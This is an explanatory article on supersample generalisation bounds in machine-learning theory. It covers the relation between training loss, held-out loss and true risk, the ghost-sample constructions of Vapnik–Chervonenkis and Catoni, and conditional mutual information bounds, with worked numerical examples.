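# Supersample bounds in learning theory: what a guarantee on the held-out half says about true risk

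## What is the difference between training loss, held-out loss and true risk?

A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about how a machine-learning model will perform on data outside its training set. Proofs of one family of these guarantees, supersample bounds, compare the model's average error on its training data (training loss) with its average error on an equally large set of points randomly held out of training (held-out loss). The two sets together make up the supersample. Someone who means to use the model wants a third quantity, its expected error on new data (true risk). Much of the subject concerns how closely these three quantities agree, and in what sense.

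### The three losses and the two gaps

In handwritten digit recognition, for example, each data point z is a pair consisting of a small greyscale image and its correct label, from 0 to 9. A learning algorithm takes n such pairs, the training data, and outputs a model w, which assigns a label to any image. The standard theory assumes that every data point is drawn independently from the same *data distribution*, a probability distribution over all possible pairs. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Nobody knows the distribution itself.

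A *loss function* scores the model on a single point. For classifying digits, the usual choice is the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. The basic supersample bounds require only that the loss stay between 0 and 1.

| Quantity | What it averages over | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| True risk, R | all points the data distribution could produce, weighted by their probability | population loss, population risk, true loss |
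| Training loss, T | the n points in the training data | empirical risk, empirical loss |
| Held-out loss, H | the n points of the supersample outside the training data | test loss, validation loss, ghost risk |

Papers use different names for the unselected points in a supersample. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (Steinke and Zakynthinou, 2020), which introduced the modern framework, calls them "ghost" samples because they exist only in the analysis and need not be collected. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) describes the corresponding points as a held-out validation or test sample. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but the loss on these points can be computed only if they are actually collected.

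Two differences matter. The *generalisation gap* is R − T, true risk minus training loss. The *held-out gap* is H − T, held-out loss minus training loss. Suppose a digit classifier errs on 0.1% of its training images and 0.8% of the held-out images, while its true risk is 1%. Its generalisation gap is then 0.9 percentage points and its held-out gap 0.7. In general

H − T = (R − T) + (H − R),

so a limit on the held-out gap limits the generalisation gap only if something also controls H − R. People who assess a model in practice compute the held-out gap, as *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of* (2026) observes, and turning a bound on it into a bound on the generalisation gap takes a further step.

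### Fresh points: unbiased but noisy

If a model is fixed before m fresh points are drawn, its loss on each point has expected value R, by the definition of true risk. The average of the m losses therefore also has expected value R. This makes the average an *unbiased* estimate of R, meaning that over many repetitions its overestimates and underestimates balance out on average.

Once the training data are given, a trained model can be treated as a fixed function when it is tested on fresh points, provided those points played no part in training. If the algorithm is randomised, the same holds for the particular model drawn. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) uses this fact, writing true risk as the conditional mean of the ghost risk given the training points. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, also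 average over training data and models, and conclude that expected held-out loss equals expected true risk. The gap between training loss and held-out loss therefore has the same mean as the gap between training loss and true risk, even though the two gaps may differ in every run.

In a single run, held-out loss differs from true risk because of sampling noise. If a classifier with a true risk of exactly 1% is tested on 100 fresh digits, it has about a 37% chance of making no errors (0.99^100), a 37% chance of making exactly one, and a 26% chance of making two or more. The average error rate over all these outcomes is 1%. With 10,000 fresh digits, the probability of making no errors falls to about 2 in 10^44.

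A general limit on this noise comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives it for sums of independent variables with arbitrary bounded ranges. For the average of m independent losses between 0 and 1 it reduces to

P(|average loss − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to a tolerable failure probability δ and solving for ε gives a margin of √(log(2/δ)/(2m)), where log is the natural logarithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss is within this margin of the true risk. At δ = 5%, the margin is about 13.6 percentage points for 100 digits and about 1.4 points for 10,000, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller.

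Hoeffding's inequality holds for every data distribution and sample size, but its margin is wide for a classifier that is rarely wrong because the bound doesn't account for the low variance of the losses. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) uses the normal approximation, which does account for variance, and reports an error rate near 1% on 10,000 test digits as 1% ± 0.2%. That margin is about a seventh of Hoeffding's. But the interval is only approximate, and the approximation is poor when there are very few errors. For example, it would give 0% ± 0% after a perfect score on 100 digits.

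MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed another 50,000 test images that went missing in the 1990s. A version of LeNet-5, an early neural network for reading digits, had an error rate of 0.82% on the usual test set and 1.08% on the recovered images, with margins of 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points. If both sets were i.i.d. samples from one distribution, chance would produce a difference that large only about once in a hundred times. So perhaps the i.i.d. assumption is wrong, or perhaps decades of reuse have made the official test set less useful. The assumption is certainly an idealisation, since just 48 people wrote 4,999 of the official test digits, and digits in the same handwriting are hardly independent draws from the population of all writers. Those 4,999 images are also unusually clean.

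### Why training loss is biased

Training loss is also an average over n independent draws from the data distribution, but it can be a worse estimate of true risk than held-out loss. As an extreme example, suppose the algorithm stores every training image with its label, returns the stored label whenever one of those images comes up again, and answers "0" to everything else. Its training loss is zero, but its true risk is about 90% if the ten digits are equally common and new images never exactly repeat old ones.

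Less absurd algorithms have the same trouble in a milder form. Empirical risk minimisation is the rule of choosing, from some class of models, the one with the lowest training loss. Call its choice ŵ, and let w* be the model in the class with the lowest true risk (assume there is one). On every dataset T(ŵ) ≤ T(w*), because ŵ is the minimiser. But w* does not depend on the data, so its training loss has expected value R(w*). And R(w*) ≤ R(ŵ), because no model in the class has a lower true risk than w*. Put together,

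E[T(ŵ)] ≤ E[T(w*)] = R(w*) ≤ E[R(ŵ)].

On average, then, the training loss of the chosen model never exceeds its true risk, and it is usually lower.

Selecting a model for its performance on the training data can make its training loss lower than its true risk. Suppose 1,024 models label digits as odd or even by tossing coins, so that each has a true risk of 50%, and someone picks the one that does best on ten training images. The probability that at least one model gets all ten right is about 63%. If that happens, the selected model has a training loss of zero, but its true risk is still 50%.

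Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, attributes the problem to whether the model or the data came first. If the model is fixed before the data are drawn, its losses on the data points are independent draws from one distribution, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. If the model is trained on the data, changing any one training point can change the model and therefore its loss on all the other points. The losses are then no longer independent, so Hoeffding's inequality can't be applied to them. The same problem arises with a held-out set once someone has used it to choose between models.

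### The same distribution, before and after

True risk is the expected loss over the distribution that produced the training data, so it does not measure how well the model will perform after conditions change. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, illustrate the difference with medical records. New patients from the same demographic, whose records the same hospital collects under the same protocol, may count as draws from the same distribution, but patients from a high-altitude city may not, because their blood oxygen levels are lower than at sea level. Predicting well for the high-altitude patients would require *out-of-distribution* generalisation, which the standard bounds do not cover.

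In the collection of handwritten digits from which MNIST derives, US Census Bureau employees wrote the training digits and high school students wrote the test digits, which were considerably harder to read. The creators of MNIST mixed the two groups so that the training and test sets would have similar distributions. That made test error a reasonable estimate of true risk, but only for this mixture of writers and this way of preparing the images. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020), which is about counting Australian ballot papers, gives the best error rate on MNIST at the time as 0.18% and warns against relying on it. Voters do not always keep their numbers inside the boxes, so testing on more MNIST digits would not turn that figure into an estimate of the error rate on ballots.

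### Three kinds of guarantee

Even when training works as it should, "the gap is small" needs a precise definition, because the gap is random. The training data are drawn at random, and many algorithms add randomness of their own, for instance in a neural network's starting weights or in the order in which it processes the images. For given training data, such an algorithm produces a probability distribution over models, called the *posterior*. Theorists compare it with a reference distribution, the *prior*. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but nothing here requires Bayes' rule.

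An *average* guarantee limits the mean gap over both datasets and models. It describes the algorithm rather than any particular model, and is useful for comparing algorithms or finding how fast the gap shrinks as n grows. It gives little information about a single trained classifier, because a mean gap of 0.9 percentage points is compatible with no gap in 99 training runs out of 100 and a gap of 90 points in the other.

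A *PAC-Bayes* guarantee (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") averages over the posterior but holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training data. This means that for most datasets, models drawn from the posterior have a small gap on average. Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, note that this fits a scenario in which each use of the algorithm draws a new model. An example would be a mail-sorting machine that draws a new network from the posterior for every envelope.

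Most people train one network and keep it, so they want a *single-draw* guarantee, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the joint draw of one dataset and one model. Hellström and colleagues consider this arguably the most relevant kind in practice. Its drawback, they point out, is that it concerns one particular algorithm, whereas many PAC-Bayes bounds hold for all posteriors simultaneously and so let a user search for the posterior with the best bound. If the algorithm is deterministic, the posterior puts all its mass on a single model and the two kinds of bound coincide. In both, the probability 1 − δ refers to the whole procedure of drawing data and training, not to the chance that a particular trained classifier is good.

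### Measuring dependence: KL divergence and mutual information

Training loss is biased because the model depends on the training data, and so a bound on the gap can start from a measure of that dependence. (The classical alternative is to bound the gap for every model in the class at once, which Hellström and Durisi describe as tending to be crude for modern algorithms.) The usual building block is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, between two probability distributions P and Q. When there are finitely many outcomes x,

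KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

Take two outcomes, heads and tails. Let P be a bent coin that lands heads 90% of the time and Q a fair one. Then

KL(P‖Q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The divergence measures how quickly tosses of the bent coin show that it is bent. Each toss adds an average of 0.37 to the logarithm of the odds in favour of "bent", so ten tosses typically favour "bent" by about 40 to 1. The divergence is zero only when P and Q are identical. Swapping the two coins gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so the divergence is not a distance. It is infinite if an outcome is possible under P but impossible under Q.

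*Mutual information* applies the same measure to a pair of random quantities. It is the KL divergence of their actual joint distribution from the joint distribution they would have if they kept the same individual distributions but were independent. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two images of a 7 goes into the training data. An observer who knows both images inspects the finished model and guesses which one it was, and is right 90% of the time whichever way the coin fell. The four combinations of coin and guess have probabilities 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. Under independence each would have 0.25. The mutual information between coin and guess is therefore

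0.9 log(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 log(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.37 nats,

the same figure as for the bent coin. An observer reduced to pure guessing would bring it to zero. One who was always right would bring it to log 2, about 0.69 nats or exactly one bit, and a single fair coin allows no more than that. The mutual information between a model and its entire training set has no such ceiling when the data are continuous. At the other extreme it is zero, when the algorithm ignores its data altogether, and then training loss is as unbiased an estimate of true risk as held-out loss.

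## How does the supersample construction work, and why was it introduced?

With continuous data, the mutual information between a model and its training set can be infinite even when the algorithm generalises well, and bounds based on it then give no guarantee. The supersample construction avoids this problem by assuming that an observer already knows 2n data points, and measuring only how much the model reveals about which n of them the algorithm used.

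### Pairs and coins

The construction has four steps.

1. Draw 2n points independently from the data distribution and write them in a table with n rows and two columns. This table is the supersample, Z̃.
2. Flip n fair coins, one per row, without looking at the points. The results S = (S₁, …, Sₙ), each 0 or 1, form the selector.
3. Take the point in column Sᵢ from each row i, and train on these n points.
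4. Hold out the other n points, the ghost sample.

For example, let each data point be a number x, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with label 1 if x is at least 0.5 and label 0 otherwise. A model is a threshold t, which gives label 1 to every number at or above t. The algorithm sets t to the smallest training x with label 1. If there is none, it returns a model that always answers 0. Here is a complete supersample with n = 3 and the selector S = (1, 1, 0).

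| Row | Column 0 | Column 1 | Coin | Training point | Held-out point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 (label 0) | 0.62 (label 1) | 1 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.55 (label 1) | 0.83 (label 1) | 1 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.12 (label 0) | 0.71 (label 1) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

The algorithm returns t = 0.62, which has a training loss of zero. It classifies the held-out points 0.31 and 0.71 correctly and 0.55 incorrectly, so its held-out loss is 1/3. Its true risk is 12%, the chance that a new x falls between 0.5 and 0.62.

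The algorithm does not receive the table or the coins. Its three training points are independent draws from the data distribution, as in ordinary training, so its average training loss and average true risk are the same in both settings.

### Why the selection is random within each pair

Each row of the supersample supplies one point to the training set and one to the held-out set, and a coin flip determines which is which. Either set can therefore contain points from both columns. In the example, two training points come from column 1 and one from column 0. The coin flips allow only 2³ = 8 of the 20 ways to divide six points into a training set and a held-out set of three points each.

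Always training on column 0 would give the same average losses, because all 2n points come independently from one distribution. The coins are useful because a proof can hold the 2n points fixed and leave only n coin flips to chance. Suppose someone fixes a model w without reference to the coins. Write Δᵢ for its loss on the column 1 point of row i minus its loss on the column 0 point. Then

H − T = (1/n) Σ σᵢΔᵢ,

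where σᵢ is +1 if the coin selects column 0 for training and −1 if it selects column 1. Swapping the two points in a row only flips a sign, and both signs are equally likely. The held-out gap of w is therefore zero on average, and for losses between 0 and 1 its standard deviation is at most 1/√n.

Many of the proofs depend on this symmetry. *Combining PAC-Bayesian and Generic Chaining Bounds* (Audibert and Bousquet, 2007) uses it to bound the average of exp(λ(H − T)) for λ > 0. This average is large if big gaps are at all common. Averaging over the random signs turns each row's factor into cosh(λΔᵢ/n). Since cosh x ≤ exp(x²/2), the product is at most exp(λ²/(2n)) when the losses lie between 0 and 1.

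The two halves are no longer symmetric once a model is trained on one of them. The threshold 0.62 errs on only one of the six points, 0.55. If someone had fixed this threshold in advance, its held-out gap would be +1/3 or −1/3 with equal probability. But the algorithm returns 0.62 only when 0.55 is in the held-out half, because otherwise it would return 0.55, so the gap for 0.62 is always +1/3. A supersample bound bounds the gap in terms of how strongly the model depends on the coins.

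### From ghost samples to exchangeable priors

The second sample is much older than the coin flips. In *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) asked when the observed frequencies of a whole class of events simultaneously approach their probabilities. If each event is "this classifier makes an error", the frequency is the classifier's training loss and the probability is its true risk. They had drafted the results by July 1966 and announced them in 1968.

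A class such as the thresholds has infinitely many members, so applying Hoeffding's inequality to each and adding up the failure probabilities gives no useful bound. Vapnik and Chervonenkis therefore introduced a second sample of the same size, n. Suppose some classifier's training loss is more than ε away from its true risk. If n is at least 2/ε², its loss on the second sample has at least an even chance of being within ε/2 of the true risk, and then its losses on the two samples differ by at least ε/2. So the probability that some classifier in the class has a training loss more than ε from its true risk is at most twice the probability that some classifier's losses on the two samples differ by at least ε/2.

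Only 2n points now matter, and on 2n points the infinitely many thresholds produce just 2n + 1 different labellings. Writing m(2n) for the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on 2n points, they proved that

P(some classifier's gap exceeds ε) ≤ 4 m(2n) exp(−ε²n/8).

For thresholds and ε = 0.1, the right-hand side is about 30% at n = 10,000 and about 2 in a million at n = 20,000. The second sample does not appear in the result. It was later named the "ghost sample", a term Steinke and Zakynthinou attribute to Luc Devroye. The 1971 proof averages over all (2n)! orderings of the points, not just swaps within rows, and uses no coins.

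The argument works for any class in which m(2n) grows slowly enough. The *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, determines whether it does. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold can label the smaller of two numbers 1 and the larger 0.

Some thirty years later, Olivier Catoni and Jean-Yves Audibert brought the ghost sample into PAC-Bayes theory. In an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, the prior must not depend on the training data. Audibert and Bousquet, who credit the idea to Catoni, let the prior depend on all 2n points as long as swapping the two points in any row leaves it unchanged. Audibert calls such a prior *almost exchangeable*. It contains no information about which point of a pair was used for training.

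Catoni, in *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds*, builds a prior by choosing one representative for each labelling and giving all the representatives equal probability. Thresholds can label the six numbers in the example in seven ways, so each representative gets probability 1/7. If the algorithm outputs one of the representatives, the KL divergence of its output from the prior is log 7, about 1.95 nats. A prior with a smooth density over all thresholds, chosen before seeing the data, would give any single threshold zero probability, so the divergence would be infinite.

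Catoni calls the second sample a "shadow sample" and allows it to be several times larger than the first. In his numerical example, a classifier from a class of VC dimension 10 errs on 20% of 1,000 training points. With 99% confidence, its error is at most 51.0% on a shadow sample of the same size and at most 48.7% on one four times as large. This small improvement brings the bound below 50%, the expected error rate of random guessing between two labels.

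### Why ordinary mutual information fails

Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017) proved in *Learners that Use Little Information* that an algorithm's training loss is usually close to its true risk if its output has low mutual information with the training data, meaning that the output reveals few bits about the data. The converse is false, since an algorithm can generalize well even when this mutual information is infinite. Thresholds, for example, have VC dimension 1 and are about as easy to learn as anything in the theory. But the threshold algorithm above returns the exact value of a training point, which on a continuous scale has infinitely many digits, so its mutual information with the data is infinite. The same is true of an algorithm that outputs the average of some normally distributed numbers.

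Bassily and colleagues proved a lower bound for every algorithm that returns a threshold and makes no training errors when that is possible. For each such algorithm, on a domain of N possible numbers, there is a data distribution for which it reveals at least on the order of (log log N)/n² bits. This grows with N, so on an infinite domain there is no finite limit on how much the algorithm can reveal. *A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (2018) removed the n² using the fact that shuffling the training examples first cannot increase the mutual information.

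This lower bound is mild in practice, because computers store numbers with finitely many digits and log log N grows very slowly. With base-2 logarithms, log log N is only 6 for 64-bit numbers. But the natural algorithm does much worse than this bound. With 1,000 training points stored as 64-bit numbers, the smallest positive example reveals more than 50 bits, nearly all of them digits that have no bearing on overfitting.

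PAC-Bayes bounds with ordinary priors have a similar weakness. Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, cite a result of Livni and Moran about a particular class of finite VC dimension. For any algorithm, there is a distribution that some classifier in the class labels perfectly, but on which either the KL divergence between posterior and prior is arbitrarily large or the true loss exceeds 1/4. This holds even if the prior depends on the data distribution.

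### Conditional mutual information

Steinke and Zakynthinou's solution was to treat the supersample as known. They define the conditional mutual information (CMI) of an algorithm A under a data distribution D as

CMI_D(A) = I(A(Z̃_S); S | Z̃),

where Z̃_S is the training half and A(Z̃_S) is the resulting model. To compute it, fix a supersample, find the mutual information between model and selector over all possible coin flips, and then average over supersamples. A distribution-free version takes the worst supersample instead of the average.

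With n = 3 this can be done by hand. Over the eight possible selectors, the algorithm returns 0.55 four times, 0.62 twice, and 0.71 and 0.83 once each. The coins determine the output completely, so the mutual information equals the output's *entropy*, the average of −log(probability):

½ log 2 + ¼ log 4 + ⅛ log 8 + ⅛ log 8 = 1.75 log 2 ≈ 1.21 nats, or 1.75 bits.

An observer who sees the threshold 0.62 can tell that 0.62 was in the training half and 0.55 was not, which settles the first two coins but leaves the third equally likely to be heads or tails. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that this algorithm reveals less than 2 bits about the coins for every supersample, however large n is. The smallest positive number in the table has a 50% chance of being selected, and if it is left out, the next smallest usually has a 50% chance too, so the training half rarely misses many of the smallest positive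 numbers in a row.

CMI always lies between 0 and n log 2 nats. *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization* (2021) points out that the upper limit is the entropy of n fair coin flips. Each data point can therefore contribute at most one bit, however many digits it has.

The relation to ordinary mutual information is exact. Because the model depends on the table and the coins only through the training data, the chain rule of information theory gives

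I(model; training data) = I(model; supersample) + CMI.

The first term on the right measures how much information the model contains about the 2n points as a group, and the second measures how much it contains about which of them were selected. For the threshold algorithm, the first term is infinite and the second is less than 2 bits. The equation also implies that CMI never exceeds ordinary mutual information, a result Grünwald and colleagues credit to *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020).

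Three simple learners mark out the scale.

- A constant learner returns the same model whatever the data. The model reveals nothing about the coins, so its CMI is 0.
- Another learner publishes its first k training points and nothing else. The observer looks them up in the table and reads off k coins. If the two points in a row always differ, the CMI is k bits, or k log 2 nats.
- A memoriser stores its whole training half. The observer can read off every coin, and the CMI is n log 2 nats, the maximum. The digit classifier that stores every training image is one such learner. It has no copies of the ghost points, so its held-out loss is about 90%, like its true risk, and a test on the held-out half exposes it at once.

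An algorithm can learn a lot and still have a low CMI. Suppose each input is a string of 20 random bits, and the label records whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd. Forty examples almost always determine the secret positions, whichever 40 the coins select. An algorithm that finds them has learned the task perfectly, but it would almost always have found the same positions from the other half of the data. By Steinke and Zakynthinou's calculation, its CMI is below 0.00003 nats.

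Grünwald and colleagues credit Audibert and Catoni with introducing almost exchangeable priors, which are conditioned on a supersample, but note that neither connected them to conditional mutual information (CMI). Grünwald and colleagues show that CMI is the smallest expected KL divergence that any such prior can achieve. In the example, the uniform prior over seven thresholds gives a KL divergence of 1.95 nats. The best prior gives the four possible outputs their actual probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which reduces the divergence to 1.21 nats on average.

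### Compression schemes and VC classes

For most algorithms nobody can list every selector, but it is often possible to count the models that could come out of one supersample. An algorithm has a *compression scheme* of size k if it can pick k of its training points and build the model from those alone. Support vector machines are a familiar example, since a few "support vectors" determine the boundary between the two classes. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that such an algorithm has

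CMI ≤ k log(2n).

Once the supersample is fixed, the model depends only on which k of the 2n points the algorithm kept. There are at most (2n)^k possibilities, so the choice has entropy at most k log(2n), and the model contains at most that much information about the coins. With n = 10,000 and k = 100, the bound is about 990 nats, compared with a maximum of 6,931.

The k log(2n) bound is larger than the k log 2 revealed by a learner that publishes k points, because it also allows for what the choice of points reveals. In the example, the threshold algorithm keeps a single training point but reveals 1.75 bits rather than one, because the observer also learns that no smaller positive number was in the training half. CMI removes a mismatch that Bassily and colleagues had already noticed: thresholds have a compression scheme of constant size, but ordinary mutual information is unbounded for them.

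A similar count works for VC classes. If a class has VC dimension d, a standard result known as the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of labellings it can produce on 2n points to at most e²nᵈ. Suppose the algorithm returns at most one model per labelling. Its output then has entropy at most log(e²nᵈ), and so

CMI ≤ d log n + 2.

For d = 10 and n = 10,000, this bound is about 94 nats. Steinke and Zakynthinou show that every such class has an empirical risk minimiser that satisfies it. The minimiser ranks all the models in advance and, when several tie for the lowest training loss, picks the one that ranks first. They conjecture that the log n is unnecessary if the algorithm's training loss can be slightly above the minimum. The threshold algorithm, at under 2 bits, shows that it is unnecessary in at least one case.

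The theorem does not cover every empirical risk minimiser. Any threshold between the largest negative and the smallest positive training example has zero training loss, so a contrived algorithm could choose one whose later digits encode the entire training set. Its CMI would be close to the maximum even though the VC dimension is 1. *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* gives the same reason why CMI has no general limit below n bits when outputs have unlimited precision.

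CMI is useful partly because it puts different kinds of argument on one scale. *Differential privacy*, for instance, requires that changing one training point changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε. This implies a CMI of at most ε²n/2, which is 50 nats for ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000. If two algorithms run independently on the same data, the CMI of the pair is at most the sum of their CMIs, and further processing of a model cannot raise its CMI. The sum rule fails if the second algorithm uses the first one's output when it analyses the data, as happens when an analyst looks at one result before deciding what to try next.

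### Imaginary and real ghost samples

The bounds k log(2n) and d log n + 2 require only the n training points and some knowledge of the algorithm, so nobody has to draw a ghost sample. Nor do they for Vapnik and Chervonenkis's theorem or the bounds in Catoni's monograph *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), where ghost, or shadow, samples appear only in the proofs. But Audibert and Bousquet's bound on true risk contains an average over the unseen second sample, which they list as a drawback because it can't be computed from the training data.

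In *transductive* learning the second sample is partly real, because the learner has its inputs but not its labels. Suppose a post office has scanned 20,000 digits, labelled a random half, and wants labels for the rest. The algorithm and whoever chooses the prior can both look at all the images. Catoni remarks that "test set" would be a better name for the shadow sample here. The post office wants a guarantee about the error rate on those 10,000 unlabelled images, so it doesn't need a bound on true risk.

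In experiments on neural networks, the ghost points are real data. Researchers collect 2n labelled examples, flip the coins to select half for training, and compute the trained model's loss on both halves. Every run therefore leaves n labelled examples out of training, which an imaginary ghost sample would not. To estimate how much the model reveals about the coins, researchers have to flip them again for the same supersample and retrain. They can try all eight selections when n = 3, but there are 2^10,000 when n = 10,000, so they use a limited number of runs and usually estimate simpler variants of CMI based on the model's losses.

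## What does a supersample bound guarantee on average?

The held-out gap and the generalisation gap have the same average over all supersamples, coin flips and random choices made by the algorithm. A bound on the average held-out gap therefore also bounds the average generalisation gap, with no extra term, even if no one collects the held-out points.

### Why the two averages agree

Three facts ensure that the held-out points are still fresh draws once training is over: the 2n points are independent of one another, whoever flipped the coins did so without looking at the points, and the algorithm received only the training half. The expected loss of the trained model W on each held-out point is therefore R(W), and

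E[H | training points, W] = R(W).

Averaging both sides over training sets and models gives E[H] = E[R]. In *Fast-Rate Loss Bounds via Conditional Information Measures with Applications to Neural Networks*, Hellström and Durisi (2020) justify calling H a test loss in the same way, by noting that the model is conditionally independent of the held-out points given the training points.

The average held-out loss and the average true risk can differ for a particular supersample. In the threshold example with three pairs, the eight possible selections give an average held-out loss of 7/24, or about 29%, but an average true risk of only about 12%. Once the supersample is fixed, the held-out half can contain only numbers from those six, so they are no longer fresh draws. Over all supersamples of three pairs, both averages are 15/64, or about 23%.

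### Deriving the basic bound

The derivation that Steinke and Zakynthinou give starts with a model that has nothing to do with the coins. Fix a supersample and a model w, and then flip the coins. Swapping the two points in row i flips the sign of their loss difference Δᵢ, and for losses between 0 and 1 this symmetry gives the inequality from the previous section,

E[exp(λ(H − T))] ≤ exp(λ²/(2n)) for every λ > 0.

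It holds for each w, so it also holds for a random model, provided the model is independent of the coins.

A trained model does depend on the coins, so we compare two distributions over pairs of a model and a selector, both for the same supersample. To sample from P, the real distribution, we flip the coins, train on the selected half, and record the model with its coins. To sample from Q, the decoupled distribution, we train a model in the same way but record it with n new flips instead of the coins used in training. The inequality above holds under Q. KL(P‖Q) is, by definition, the mutual information between the model and the coins for this supersample.

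The next step is a *change of measure*, which rewrites an average under Q as an average under P. Each outcome's probability under Q is its probability under P multiplied by exp(−log(P/Q)), so

E_P[exp(λ(H − T) − log(P/Q))] ≤ exp(λ²/(2n)).

Jensen's inequality states that the exponential of an average is at most the average of the exponentials. Applying it to the left-hand side and taking logarithms gives

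λ E_P[H − T] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + λ²/(2n).

Steinke and Zakynthinou treat these two steps as a single lemma. It is named after Donsker and Varadhan, but is also known as the Gibbs variational principle, which supposedly dates back to 1902.

Now average over supersamples. The KL term becomes the CMI, and dividing by λ gives

E[H − T] ≤ CMI/λ + λ/(2n).

A small λ makes CMI/λ large, and a large λ makes λ/(2n) large. The best choice is λ = √(2n·CMI), which makes both terms equal to √(CMI/(2n)). The same argument works for T − H, because the signs are symmetric. Finally, E[H] = E[R] allows R to replace H:

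|E[R − T]| ≤ √(2·CMI/n).

Only this last replacement requires the model to be independent of the held-out points. The earlier steps rely on the coins being fair and independent of the table. An algorithm that memorised all 2n points, including the held-out ones, would have a CMI of zero and a held-out gap of zero, as the derivation requires, but its true risk could still be 90%.

*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) describes the gap as a signed correlation between the selector and the loss. On average, held-out loss can exceed training loss only if the loss differences are correlated with the coins, which requires the model to contain information about the coins.

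### Variations on the derivation

The optimal λ depends on the CMI, which is a fixed number for a given algorithm and data distribution, so optimizing λ adds no penalty to the bound. Banerjee and Montúfar (2021), in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds*, warn that this is not true of high-probability bounds, where the best λ would depend on the data. They also prove the average bound for any prior that depends only on the supersample, with the expected KL divergence between posterior and prior in place of the CMI. Using such a prior avoids computing the exact CMI, which requires the distribution of models over all 2ⁿ selections. The bound remains valid if the prior is poorly chosen, but it is looser.

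Treating each row separately can make the bound much tighter. In the version that *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* takes as standard, the average gap is at most

(1/n) Σ √(2Iᵢ),

where Iᵢ is the information that the model's two losses on row i reveal about coin i, given the supersample. Consider a learner that publishes its first 100 training points out of 10,000. Its CMI is 100 bits, or 69 nats, and the basic bound is 0.118. Row by row, 100 of the terms involve at most log 2 nats and the other 9,900 involve none, so the bound is 0.0118. The average gap cannot exceed 0.01, because only 100 rows can contribute to it.

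*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples* (Wang and Mao, 2023) derives several further improvements in the same setting. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026) conditions on less of the supersample at a time and gives examples where this tightens the bound.

The restriction to losses between 0 and 1 matters only because it limits the size of the differences Δᵢ. Suppose instead that any model's losses on two data points differ by at most Δ, which may depend on the points. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that the average gap is then at most √(2·CMI·E[Δ²]/n), where the expectation is over two random data points. For example, this covers squared error in linear regression if the weights are bounded and the data have finite fourth moments.

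### Faster rates when training loss is small

When the CMI is small compared with n, the square root makes the bound much larger than CMI/n. The square root comes from the term λ²/(2n), which grows with λ and so limits how large λ can usefully be. Steinke and Zakynthinou remove this term by comparing the held-out loss H with γT, a multiple of the training loss T with γ > 1.

Take one row whose two losses are a and b, and let a fair coin decide which of them is the training loss. The average of exp(λ(held-out loss − γ × training loss)) has a linear part, λ(1 − γ)(a + b)/2. If γ = 1 this vanishes, and only the positive quadratic part is left. If γ > 1 it is negative and can cancel the quadratic part, which is at most (e^λ − 1 − λ)(1 + γ²)(a + b)/2 for losses between 0 and 1. The average is therefore at most 1 whenever

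λ(γ − 1) ≥ (e^λ − 1 − λ)(1 + γ²).

With γ = 2 and λ = 1/3, the left side is 0.333 and the right side is 0.311, so the condition holds. Multiplying over the n rows and changing measure as before gives nλE[H − γT] ≤ CMI, and hence

E[R] ≤ 2E[T] + 3·CMI/n.

This is a fast-rate bound because the information term enters as CMI/n, with no square root. In exchange, the training loss is multiplied by 2. Hellström and Durisi show that λ must stay below 0.37 for any γ, so this argument can't reduce the coefficient on CMI/n from 3 to below about 2.7.

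If training loss is always zero, there is a better bound still:

E[R] ≤ CMI/(n log 2).

For the 0–1 loss, we can prove the bound by counting coins. A model with zero training loss makes no errors on training points, so any point in the table where it errs is in the held-out half. Each held-out error therefore reveals one coin, as the error on 0.55 does in the threshold example. A model with nH held-out errors leaves at most n − nH coins undetermined, so the CMI is at least log 2 times the expected number of held-out errors, nE[H]. Dividing by n log 2 and replacing E[H] with E[R] gives the bound. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove it for all losses between 0 and 1.

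The constant log 2 is the best possible. A contrived memoriser could answer correctly on its training points and wrongly on everything else, which would give it a true risk of 1. Its CMI can't exceed n log 2, so a bound with a larger constant would put its true risk below 1.

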